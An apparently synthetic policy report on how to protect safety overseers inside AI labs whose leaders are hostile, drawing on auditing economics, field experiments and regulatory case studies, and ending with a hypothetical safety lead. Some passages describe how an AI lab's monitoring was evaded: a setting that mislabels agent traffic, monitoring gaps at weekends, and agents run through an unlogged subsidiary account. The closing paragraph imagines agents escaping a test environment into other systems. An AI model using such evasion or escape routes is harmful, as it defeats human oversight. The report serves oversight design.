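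A separate reporting line can also be used to enforce conformity. Besides reporting to the Party, the Soviet military's Main Political Directorate helped select and assess officers, supervised military newspapers and publishers, and controlled social science teaching at military academies. Its influence over careers let the Party reward agreement and punish dissent on matters unrelated to a unit's ability to fight.

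Anton Leicht objects that officials placed in American labs would resemble Chinese Party committees, and his objection is strongest here. A government could begin by asking its staff to look for dangerous models, then ask them to find out why a model criticises the president or which researchers have talked to journalists. The staff would not need any new access to answer, because an official who can read a lab's internal messages to look for safety problems can also see which employees oppose the government.

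## What theory and studies say about reporting lines, pay and rotation

Soviet commanders and political officers often gained more by hiding a problem together than by reporting it. An economic model from the 1980s describes this kind of bargain and what must change before an overseer will report honestly. Researchers have since studied some of the remedies among environmental auditors, factory auditors, internal auditors and bank risk officers. The evidence is strongest on who pays the overseer and weaker on reporting lines and rotation.

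### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with three members in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) and published a later version of the model in 1986. An agent does the work, a principal wants it done well but cannot watch, and a supervisor watches and reports to the principal. In one example, a worker makes parts and the supervisor checks a sample for faults. If the principal can see every payment, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

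A fixed salary fails once the worker can secretly do the supervisor a favour. The supervisor earns the same whether or not the report mentions the faulty parts, so even a small favour can be enough to keep the supervisor quiet. If the principal sees only that the parts arrived, not how good they are, the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole thought the favours were mostly not money.

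A simplified version of the model shows when a supervisor will report honestly. It assumes that the supervisor cares only about money and can hide a fault but not invent one.

1. The report would cost the agent an amount B, so the agent will spend up to B to stop it.
2. Secret favours are usually worth less to the supervisor than they cost the agent. A promised job may never materialise, for example. If each dollar the agent spends is worth k dollars to the supervisor, the best possible offer is worth k × B.
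3. The supervisor therefore reports only if the reward for reporting, R, is greater than k × B.

Suppose an assessor at an AI lab finds that the monitoring software has missed some of what a model did. If the finding gets out, a manager will lose a $200,000 bonus. The manager can offer the assessor favours, such as help in getting a job, but these are worth half as much to the assessor as they cost the manager. The reward for reporting must therefore exceed $100,000, the value to the assessor of the manager's best offer.

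The manager may also be able to get the assessor dismissed. If a report carries a 30% risk of dismissal, and dismissal would cost the assessor $400,000 in earnings, reporting has an expected cost of $120,000. The reward must now exceed $220,000. Re-checks lower the reward needed. If a second team re-checks a fifth of all reports, and an assessor caught hiding a fault loses $300,000 in future work, silence has an expected cost of $60,000.

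| Situation | Calculation | The reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The manager can offer favours | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The manager can also get the assessor dismissed | $100,000 + $120,000 | $220,000 |
| A second team re-checks a fifth of reports | $100,000 + $120,000 − $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Removal protection also cuts the risk of dismissal to 5% | $100,000 + $20,000 − $60,000 | $60,000 |
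| A cooling-off period also cuts the value of favours to a tenth of their cost | $20,000 + $20,000 − $60,000 | Nothing, so a fixed salary is enough |

A manager gives up less by threatening dismissal than by offering a favour, because the manager never has to carry out a threat that works. In this example, if nobody re-checks the reports, even an assessor who would refuse every favour needs a reward of more than $120,000 to make up for the risk of dismissal.

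Bigger rewards for reporting faults soon become unaffordable. If a finding would delay a launch and cost the lab $50 million, the lab could offer the assessor favours worth $25 million, which no nonprofit could match. Large rewards would also tempt assessors to exaggerate minor faults. It is usually more practical to make favours less valuable, dismissal harder and concealment riskier.

People also report problems because they think it is right. Carmen Segarra refused to change her finding about Goldman Sachs even though her fixed salary gave her no financial reason to refuse. In the model, conscience works like an additional reward for reporting. But conscience varies from person to person, and a manager who can influence who gets the job can choose someone more accommodating.

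The agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this bargain to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition may not hold at an AI lab, where METR and Redwood received more logs in six days than their staff could read. An assessor who skims the logs has no findings to conceal, so someone re-checking the report would find no false statement in it.

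Much of Tirole's evidence for such alliances came from sociology. Michel Crozier had studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that it was hard to get information from the foremen about their shops. His work shows that these alliances exist, but he did not test ways to break them.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

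A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some of them.

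Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
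- A central fund paid the auditors, at first a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

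The researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants in the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

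The new system reduced false readings of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

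The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom punished small violations severely. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant could expect severe punishment. An AI lab could similarly receive accurate safety reports and change very little if its board seldom acted on them.

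The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably depend on one another. Central payment does little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if lenient auditors win the next contract. Random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to pay for an honest audit. Without re-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep making up the numbers.

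Two comparisons offer some clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the trend and to the other plants. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system. The researchers randomised neither comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

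The bonus rewarded agreement with a second measurement, not the number of violations an auditor found, so it gave auditors no reason to exaggerate. An AI lab has no instrument to measure whether a safety case is sound, but a second team could rerun some of an assessor's tests or reread a random sample of the logs. The assessor's employer could then base part of the assessor's pay on how well the results agreed.

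Duflo and colleagues followed the system for only two years, and warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was also prepared to act. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. The experiment did not test retaliation, because plants could not dismiss the auditors assigned to them.

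Factory audits also suggest that it matters who pays the auditor. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. This is only a correlation, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may treat their workers better. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study had no second measurement of conditions to check the audits against. Its result is still consistent with that experiment, although the industries are very different.

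Transluce avoids some of this pressure by taking no payment from OpenAI. But the six companies in the White House Accord are to hire their own auditors, much as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

### Reporting to the board

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk of fraud to the board's audit committee than when they had to report it to management, and they responded by rating the risk lower. This contradicts the assumption behind many internal auditing rules that auditors will be more candid if they report to the committee instead of to management.

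One possible reason is that reporting a high risk to the committee means accusing managers to their superiors, and the auditor still has to work with those managers. The committee may also ask why the auditor did not find the problem earlier. Norman and colleagues concluded that the audit committee could itself threaten auditors' independence. But their experiment measured judgements in an exercise, so it cannot show how auditors would behave over several years in a real company. Lower ratings are also not necessarily less accurate.

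Other experiments suggest that the effect of a reporting line depends on an auditor's career prospects. Some companies use internal audit to train future managers, who spend a short time there before moving on. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) examines this practice. In a separate experiment, auditors in such a department leaned towards management's preferences when they reported to senior managers. The reporting line made no significant difference when the department was not a training ground. In another experiment, 117 certified internal auditors did not appear more willing to report a breakdown in risk procedures when they had a strong relationship with the audit committee. This fits the Boeing survey, in which many people worried about reporting undue pressure even though nearly all knew how to do it.

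Studies of banks are more encouraging. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 American banks during the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed better, on measures that included shareholder returns during the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, created an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Using data from 2000 to 2008, they found that companies with higher scores took less risk, after accounting for size, profitability, the chief executive's financial incentives and lasting differences between the companies. The published version (2013) extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010. Companies that had scored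 higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it.

The index combines several features of risk management, so it cannot isolate the effect of reporting to the board. Causation is also hard to establish in both studies, because a bank whose leaders become more cautious may strengthen its risk department and cut its risky lending at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, but such a correction is less reliable than the random assignment in Gujarat.

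The banks largely chose their own arrangements, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with a hostile lab. A chief executive who gives the risk officer a direct line to the board is probably more willing than most to hear bad news. These studies may therefore show how well independent oversight works when leaders accept it, but little about banks whose leaders wanted to keep the risk officer away from the directors.

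The experiments and the bank studies conflict only in part, because the experiments examine what an individual auditor is willing to write or report, while the bank studies examine how a whole company performed. Chief risk officers are also senior executives, with more standing than most internal auditors. Direct access to the board may help people with that standing and frighten people without it, but none of these studies tests this.

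### China's environmental bureaus

Starting in 2016, China changed who local environmental bureaus report to, whether or not local leaders wanted the change. The bureaus had answered both to the local government, which also had to keep the economy growing, and to the environmental bureau one level up. The reform made county bureaus report directly to the city's environmental bureau and took them out of the county government's control. It also gave provincial authorities more control over the city bureaus.

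*Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources* (2024) examined the reform using national data and fieldwork in five provinces, and concluded that centralising enforcement in this way can reduce air pollution. The title refers to two possible reasons. Local officials and factory owners may have lost their influence over the inspectors, or the inspectors may have gained more money, staff and equipment. The first would be an effect of independence, but the government might have achieved the second under the old reporting line by increasing the budget.

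Vertical management can change both the reporting line and control of the budget, which makes their effects difficult to separate. *Cutting ties with local bureaucrats*, a study of pollution by individual firms, covers a version that began decades ago and spread county by county. This version moved control of the agencies' resources from local governments to higher environmental authorities. The findings therefore offer stronger support for changing the reporting line and budget control together than for changing the reporting line alone.

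The reform also depended on higher officials wanting cleaner air more than local ones did. Moving an inspector's reporting line up a level does not help if the new superior has the same reasons to protect the factory. CAISSI's staff may face the same risk at the White House.

### How long an overseer should stay

Tirole argued that long relationships make secret bargains easier to keep. A supervisor who expects to work with the same agent for years can do a favour now and expect one in return later. Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why governments move civil servants between posts.

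The factory audits are consistent with this. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the audit team had visited the supplier before. Returning auditors may have become more lenient, but factories may also have fixed the problems found last time. Without an independent re-check, it is hard to know how much each explanation accounts for.

Short and colleagues also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations. Rotation can therefore make violations less likely to be found if it replaces a knowledgeable assessor with a novice. New examiners at JPMorgan had this problem, and a lab's systems change faster than a bank's, so an assessor who left after a year might never catch up. Duflo and colleagues suggested that when a client's books are hard for an auditor to learn, it may be better to assign auditors for more than a year at a time.

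None of these studies compares different lengths of stay for people who work full time inside the organisation they oversee, so they give a lab no basis for choosing between, say, two years and five. Staggered departures would preserve knowledge of the systems, but they would also give staff with old friendships more time to influence new arrivals.

Gujarat already had a form of rotation before the experiment. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, yet false readings were still common. Each plant chose and paid its next audit firm too, and a firm known for leniency could expect more work from other plants.

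## Which protections would hold in a hostile AI lab

Leaders used the same few tactics against inspectors, examiners, monitors and researchers, but the protections they ran into varied a great deal.

| Overseer | Tactic | Protection in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety researchers, 2026 | Removal (for misconduct, OpenAI says) | Internal channels, and whistleblower laws that probably did not apply | OpenAI dismissed all three, with no known independent review |
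| Apollo's assessors at OpenAI, 2026 | Information cut-off, which OpenAI disputes | A right to explain limits publicly | Apollo publicised the dispute but had not won wider access by early December |
| Inspectors at nuclear weapons sites, 2018–2022 | Information cut-off | Access by statute, without power to stop work | Congress strengthened the law, and detailed terms followed almost four years after the first restriction |
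| Inspectors at Davis-Besse, to 2002 | False statements by plant staff | Immediate access, and an agency that could close the plant | Inspectors missed the corrosion, and the agency let the reactor keep running |
| Bank examiners at JPMorgan, to 2012 | Information cut-off | A legal right to examine everything | Examiners recovered one report by complaining and did not notice that others were missing |
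| Carmen Segarra at the New York Fed, 2012 | Pressure, then removal, by her own superiors | A narrow whistleblower statute | She lost her job and her lawsuit |
| Boeing's certification staff, before 2020 | Pressure, and little contact with the FAA | A legal duty to act independently | The FAA did not hear important facts about the 737 MAX |
| Boeing's certification staff, since 2020 | Pressure to sign | A ban on interference, and direct contact with the FAA | By the FAA's account, one member held firm, and Boeing paid a fine |
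| Apple's monitor, 2013–2015 | Information cut-off | A court order | Apple improved its rules, but the monitor could not check its conduct |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | Removal | 30 days' notice to Congress | A judge found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated nobody |
| A German data protection officer, 2018 | Removal | Dismissal only for a serious cause | The courts voided the dismissal |
| Soviet political officers | Co-optation | The Party's backing, and at times a veto over orders | By Colton's account, they helped commanders hide failings |
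| Environmental auditors in Gujarat | Co-optation | Random assignment, central pay and re-checks | False readings fell by about 80% |

In most of these cases the leaders acted first, and the overseer then had to find help. Those who recovered their access or their post had support from someone the leaders could not overrule, such as Congress for the nuclear inspectors and the courts for the German officer. The cases differ most in the consequences of obstruction, which were far more serious at commercial reactors than at the weapons sites. AI labs are closer to the weapons sites in this respect, since an American lab needs no licence to train a model. Sometimes the threat came from outside the organisation under inspection. Segarra's own superiors dismissed her, and the president dismissed the inspectors general.

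### Seeing what the lab does

With default access, an overseer can open whatever a comparable employee can open, and the lab has to justify any exception. The usual alternative is a list of approved files and people, which fails when nobody knows in advance where the problem lies. Charnock and colleagues report that during three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the traffic of Anthropic's agents look like something else, making the monitoring software much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An assessor who had to request files by name would probably never have asked for the relevant one.

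Access this broad makes leaks more likely. To limit them, a lab can use company laptops and activity logs, and screen the notes that assessors take out of the building. Gomez and colleagues suggest sorting information into tiers and restricting the most dangerous material, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to closed rooms or short monitored sessions. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo time-limited access to the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Charnock and colleagues add that assessors with a strict cooling-off period may be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than employees, who can often move there directly.

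Internal safety staff already work under the lab's security controls, so giving them access by default adds little security risk. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that a developer's own auditors can best understand its technology if gatekeepers inside the company do not restrict them. Government liaison staff need tighter limits, because a government could use them to look for its critics. A law could limit officials' searches to listed safety subjects, require a record of every search, and have a court or another independent office check the records. A determined government could still misuse the access, but it would leave evidence.

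When a lab refuses a request, it should explain why in writing within a couple of days, name the person who refused, and send copies to the board and to someone outside the lab. Silence should count as a refusal, because managers at Savannah River slowed inspectors down without refusing anything. Since 2019, the energy secretary has had to give the nuclear safety board written notice of denials. But a lab can still refuse for a bad reason if nobody with authority reads the explanation. The Department of Homeland Security sometimes cited "management preference" when it refused its inspector general.

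To discourage labs from withholding technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors who cannot see it should give only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. That would work well for assessors, because a lab may want to advertise their approval. An employee may not dare to complain about a manager's refusal, so the access system should record refusals automatically. Officials who are refused access could report it to the legislature.

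Written reasons help only if the overseer knows what to ask for. A direct read-only feed would send the lab's monitoring records to the overseer automatically. Charnock and colleagues point out that European Central Bank inspectors already get read-only access to relevant systems at the banks they visit. An alarm for missing data would have alerted the examiners overseeing JPMorgan on the same day their reports stopped arriving.

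Gomez and colleagues describe a fuller version, continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests a company's controls. It spares engineers repeated requests for documents, but it is expensive to build, gathers a lot of sensitive data in one place, and itself needs checking. An internal team could receive the whole feed, assessors could read it on machines in the lab, and officials could receive only the alarms. These limits would protect trade secrets and keep a government from browsing employees' work.

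A feed can still mislead. Anthropic's mislabelled traffic would have been missing from any feed that relied on the same labels, so an overseer needs a second record to check the feed against, such as the lab's computing bills. Someone also has to understand the data, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to do.

Employees may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that assessors cannot see, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Lawyers may encourage this, because a court can order a company to hand over what an outside reviewer wrote. A court ordered Capital One to hand over the report of a consultant it had hired to investigate a data breach. The officials who closed the deliberations at Pantex were similarly worried that people would not speak frankly.

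One compromise is to let engineers brainstorm in private but let the overseer attend every meeting that decides on a release or a training run. The overseer would report problems from those meetings without naming the people who raised them. Executives could still decide in private beforehand, but they would then have to defend the decision in front of the overseer.

### Reporting without a filter

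An unfiltered report goes to management and an outside recipient at the same time. The lab may attach corrections but may not change the text. The same rule applies to department heads who forward an inspector general's report. The recipient should be a named office with a duty to reply. Ed Pierson wrote to every Boeing director before the second 737 MAX crash, and none answered.

Proposals for internal audit contain most of what internal safety staff would need for an independent reporting line. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies a model that is popular in finance. The teams that build the product are the first line of risk management, the specialists who support and challenge them are the second, and internal audit is the third. Most safety researchers are in the second line, under management. Internal auditors report to the board, and Schuett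 suggests that they could also receive reports from whistleblowers. A researcher whose manager has suppressed a finding could then reach the directors through the auditors.

Schuett concedes that senior managers can capture an audit team. Auditors may also hold back of their own accord, as in the experiment where they rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the audit committee. Sending the directors every finding each month would probably help, because sending a bad one would then be less of an accusation. The directors may still side with the chief executive, so the auditors also need a recipient outside the company, such as California's attorney general, to whom safety staff can already report under SB 53.

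Assessors would report to their own employer and the lab's board, and in serious cases to a government agency. Government liaison staff also need a second recipient for their reports, because their superiors may want to suppress a finding. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a dedicated inspector general's office for a government-led project to build advanced AI. A similar office could receive reports from officials placed in private labs, though the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 show how easily its head could be removed.

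Reports can reach someone independent without being made public, which answers part of the worry about secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the full text to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and letting auditors publish a summarised or redacted version. The right to redact should be narrow, and the lab should have to mark every cut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* lacked some supporting context, and Charnock and colleagues note that it did not mark each omission. A neutral reader with access to the full text could settle disputes over cuts, though this would delay each report somewhat. Internal reports to the board would need no redaction, while officials' public reports would also have to leave out classified material.

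Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a lab block the findings if it disclosed that an assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but a hostile chief executive would use it the first time an assessor found something serious. Charnock and colleagues themselves want guarantees that labs cannot block publication.

A lab gives up very little by granting the right to describe restrictions, because the descriptions need not reveal any secrets. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency", and its head of research has since complained publicly about the scope of its work at OpenAI. Readers of Apollo's reports will at least know not to expect firm conclusions. Internal staff have less freedom to speak publicly, so they should be able to record such limits in their reports to the board and the regulator. Officials could publish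 how many requests each lab refused.

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by four assurance levels, which would make these warnings easier to compare. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because the top two are not yet feasible. For now, an honest auditor at a hostile lab would have to say that the lab might be deceiving them.

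### Getting an answer

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. A reply deadline at least forces someone to decide. The lab might have three working days to accept or reject a serious finding in writing, and a month for a minor one. The energy secretary already has to answer the nuclear safety board's recommendations in writing.

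A willing lab can act quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' work unmonitored. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Setting a deadline for every finding would create too much paperwork for engineers, so overseers would have to grade their findings and use the top grade sparingly.

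If the lab misses a deadline, software should automatically send the finding to the next recipient, so that no overseer has to decide whether to go over a manager's head. OpenAI's executives reportedly received a warning before the Hugging Face breach, but there is no public account of it reaching the directors. At the weapons sites, letters to the secretary soon brought in most of the overdue documents.

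The clock should start with the overseer's first draft, because Segarra's superiors pressed her to change her finding before she had filed it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) acknowledges a common complaint in other industries that internal audit steps in too late and teams up with management, although it does not treat this as inherent. An automatic clock deals with lateness, but not with an auditor who has sided with management and never starts it.

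The final recipient of a finding would depend on which kind of overseer reported it. An employee's finding could go to the attorney general, and an assessor's to an agency named in the contract. An official's finding should go to both the official's own agency and a congressional committee. Findings about unreleased models will contain secrets, which is a reason to keep the number of recipients small and vet them in advance.

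Limited stop authority would let an overseer pause one activity, such as a release or the next stage of a training run, for perhaps 72 hours. Only an outside panel could extend the pause. The time limit reduces the harm from false alarms and answers much of the objection about delay. The Red Army made a similar compromise in 1925, when political assistants kept their countersignature for Party matters but lost it for tactics. The NRC's slowness over Davis-Besse also supports short pauses, because an inspector may be readier to order a three-day pause than an agency is to order a shutdown. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption.

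A safety lead could hold the power to order a pause under the lab's charter, and an official could hold it under a law. Giving it to a private assessor is harder to justify because assessors are not accountable to the public, so they might instead ask the board committee for a pause. A government could use an official's power to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring written reasons and a quick court hearing would limit this abuse, but a well-timed pause could still hurt a company before a judge reviewed it.

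### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An overseer the lab picks and pays has a reason to please it. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, LawAI raises this objection to a group of American proposals under which the government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, who compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers.

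Supporters of this model may be right that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and can keep their standards current. But developers would typically still choose and pay them. Official certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. This gives the insurer a better incentive than a verifier has when it keeps its fee whatever happens. But an insurer has little reason to worry about losses above its policy limit, or about harms for which no court would hold the lab liable. The insurer would also need people inside the lab to tell it what the risks were.

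Brundage and colleagues would keep the auditors but change their terms. They propose standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation under government-approved standards. This could be combined with the Gujarat system. Labs would pay a levy into a fund, and the accrediting body would assign the assessors, pay them, and have a second team re-check some of their work. A lab could reject an individual assessor for a stated security reason but could not choose the replacement. The accrediting body would then become the obvious target for lobbying.

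Central pay does not remove every temptation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives an offer of four times their salary from the company under evaluation and also worries about being invited back.

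Some organisations have rules that address part of this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Apollo Research keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. Neither rule would cover the job offer, but a ban on discussing employment during an assessment, followed by a cooling-off period, would come closer.

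Labs have to employ their own safety staff, so paying most of those staff centrally is unrealistic. Gomez and colleagues think an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the lab while adding people who work for other employers. But in a hostile lab, the head of audit would be the obvious person to replace with someone compliant. An independent board committee should therefore set the head's pay and budget, and an outside body should approve the appointment.

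### Dismissal, rotation and the next job

Protection against removal has worked best where leaders needed someone else's approval to dismiss a person. The need for a separate board's consent kept the director of Voice of America in his post, but a 30-day notice period did not prevent the dismissal of the inspectors general. A rule protecting a safety lead should also cover transfers, pay cuts and loss of access to systems, since managers can retaliate without dismissing anyone.

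A lab must be able to act against someone who really has leaked a model's weights. It could suspend that person's access immediately but keep paying them until an outside panel had examined the evidence in private, within perhaps two weeks. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to show the panel its case against Korbak, Balesni and Wang, without publishing trade secrets. The panel would need members who understand the technology, and the lab would sometimes have to pay a bad employee for a few extra weeks. That seems tolerable if the rule covers only a few senior posts.

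Rotation has less evidence behind it, and newcomers at JPMorgan took a long time to learn the bank. For organisations too small to rotate people, Charnock and colleagues suggest instead that staff based outside the lab periodically review the embedded team's findings. This keeps the embedded team's knowledge and adds a reviewer who has no friends at the lab.

An overseer with a guaranteed next job would have less to lose. Labs could pay into a fund that gives a departing safety lead two years' work at a university or research group, and the host could also sponsor a visa. None of the cases tests this directly. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which auditors who expected to become managers leaned towards management's wishes when they reported to senior managers. The fund would cost little compared with a lab's wage bill, but it might protect some poor performers, so the panel should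 be able to withhold the benefit after serious misconduct.

| Protection | Internal safety staff | Embedded assessors | Government liaison staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | A board committee, with outside approval of the most senior post | An accrediting body, from a levy on labs | Their agency, from a budget the lab cannot affect |
| Consent to removal | An outside panel | The accrediting body | Hard to guarantee, because a president may be able to remove them or their superiors |
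| Rotation | Little for researchers, more for auditors | Staggered terms, or outside review of findings | Staggered terms with an upper limit, such as the NRC's seven years |
| Next job | Two years' funded work elsewhere | Another assignment from their employer | A right to return to their agency |

### One safety lead under two sets of rules

Suppose a lab uses an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor. The safety lead, Lind, finds that the monitoring software often stops working at weekends, when the model's agents do much of their work. Engineers think repairing it would delay the new model by a month, and the chief executive does not want to wait.

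At first Lind's reporting line exists only on paper, in a charter clause that has her present a report to the board every quarter. The chief executive moves the logs to a new system, and her request for access sits in a queue for "security review". He offers her a promotion and shares that will pay out if the model is finished on time. When she declines, he sets up a small launch group to make the remaining decisions and leaves her out of it.

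The company's lawyers edit Lind's quarterly report and replace her warning with a sentence about an ongoing review of monitoring. She then shows an extract from the old logs to an outside assessor, as she has often done before. The company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information, and the lab finishes the model a week later. The chief executive has an innocent explanation for every step, and the directors have read only the lawyers' sentence.

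In this version of the case, Lind has the full set of protections. When the chief executive moves the logs, the feed stops, and an alarm reaches Lind, the assessors and the board committee within minutes. The chief executive has two days to explain the move in writing. He cites security, and the committee tells him to restore the feed by Friday. He cannot offer Lind the shares, because the committee sets her pay and forbids bonuses tied to a launch. He can still form his launch group, but under the charter its decisions have no force without her written opinion.

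Nobody answers Lind's finding within the three-day deadline, so the software sends it to the committee and the attorney general. Lind pauses the training run for 72 hours. The outside panel extends the pause until engineers have repaired the monitor, which takes nine days.

The chief executive then accuses her of leaking the extract. The lab suspends her access but keeps her on full pay, and her deputy takes over the feed and the power to pause. The panel reads the evidence, finds that her job allowed her to share the extract, and refuses to let the lab dismiss her. If she had sent it to a competitor, the panel would have consented to her dismissal.

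A more careful chief executive could still evade all these protections by having three trusted engineers run the agents through a subsidiary's cloud account that none of the logs cover. The feed would look complete. Lind might discover the scheme from the subsidiary's computing bills if she had the right to see them. Otherwise she would depend on one of the three engineers to disclose it.

After two years with the same colleagues, Lind herself might come to think of the weekend gaps as normal and never write the finding, so no deadline would start and no panel would meet. A second team that re-checked a sample of weekends might notice the problem, as long as its members had not come to think the same way.

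People outside the lab may also fail to protect embedded safety staff. The panel cannot extend a pause if most of its seats are empty, as the nuclear safety board's were by late 2025. The attorney general may be reluctant to confront one of the state's largest employers, and federal officials may want the new model as much as the chief executive does.

All of these procedures take days, while agents could break out of a test environment and into another company's systems over a weekend. By the time Lind saw the logs on Monday, she could only help investigate. Only automatic shutdown software would have acted in time, and she would have needed to test it before that weekend.
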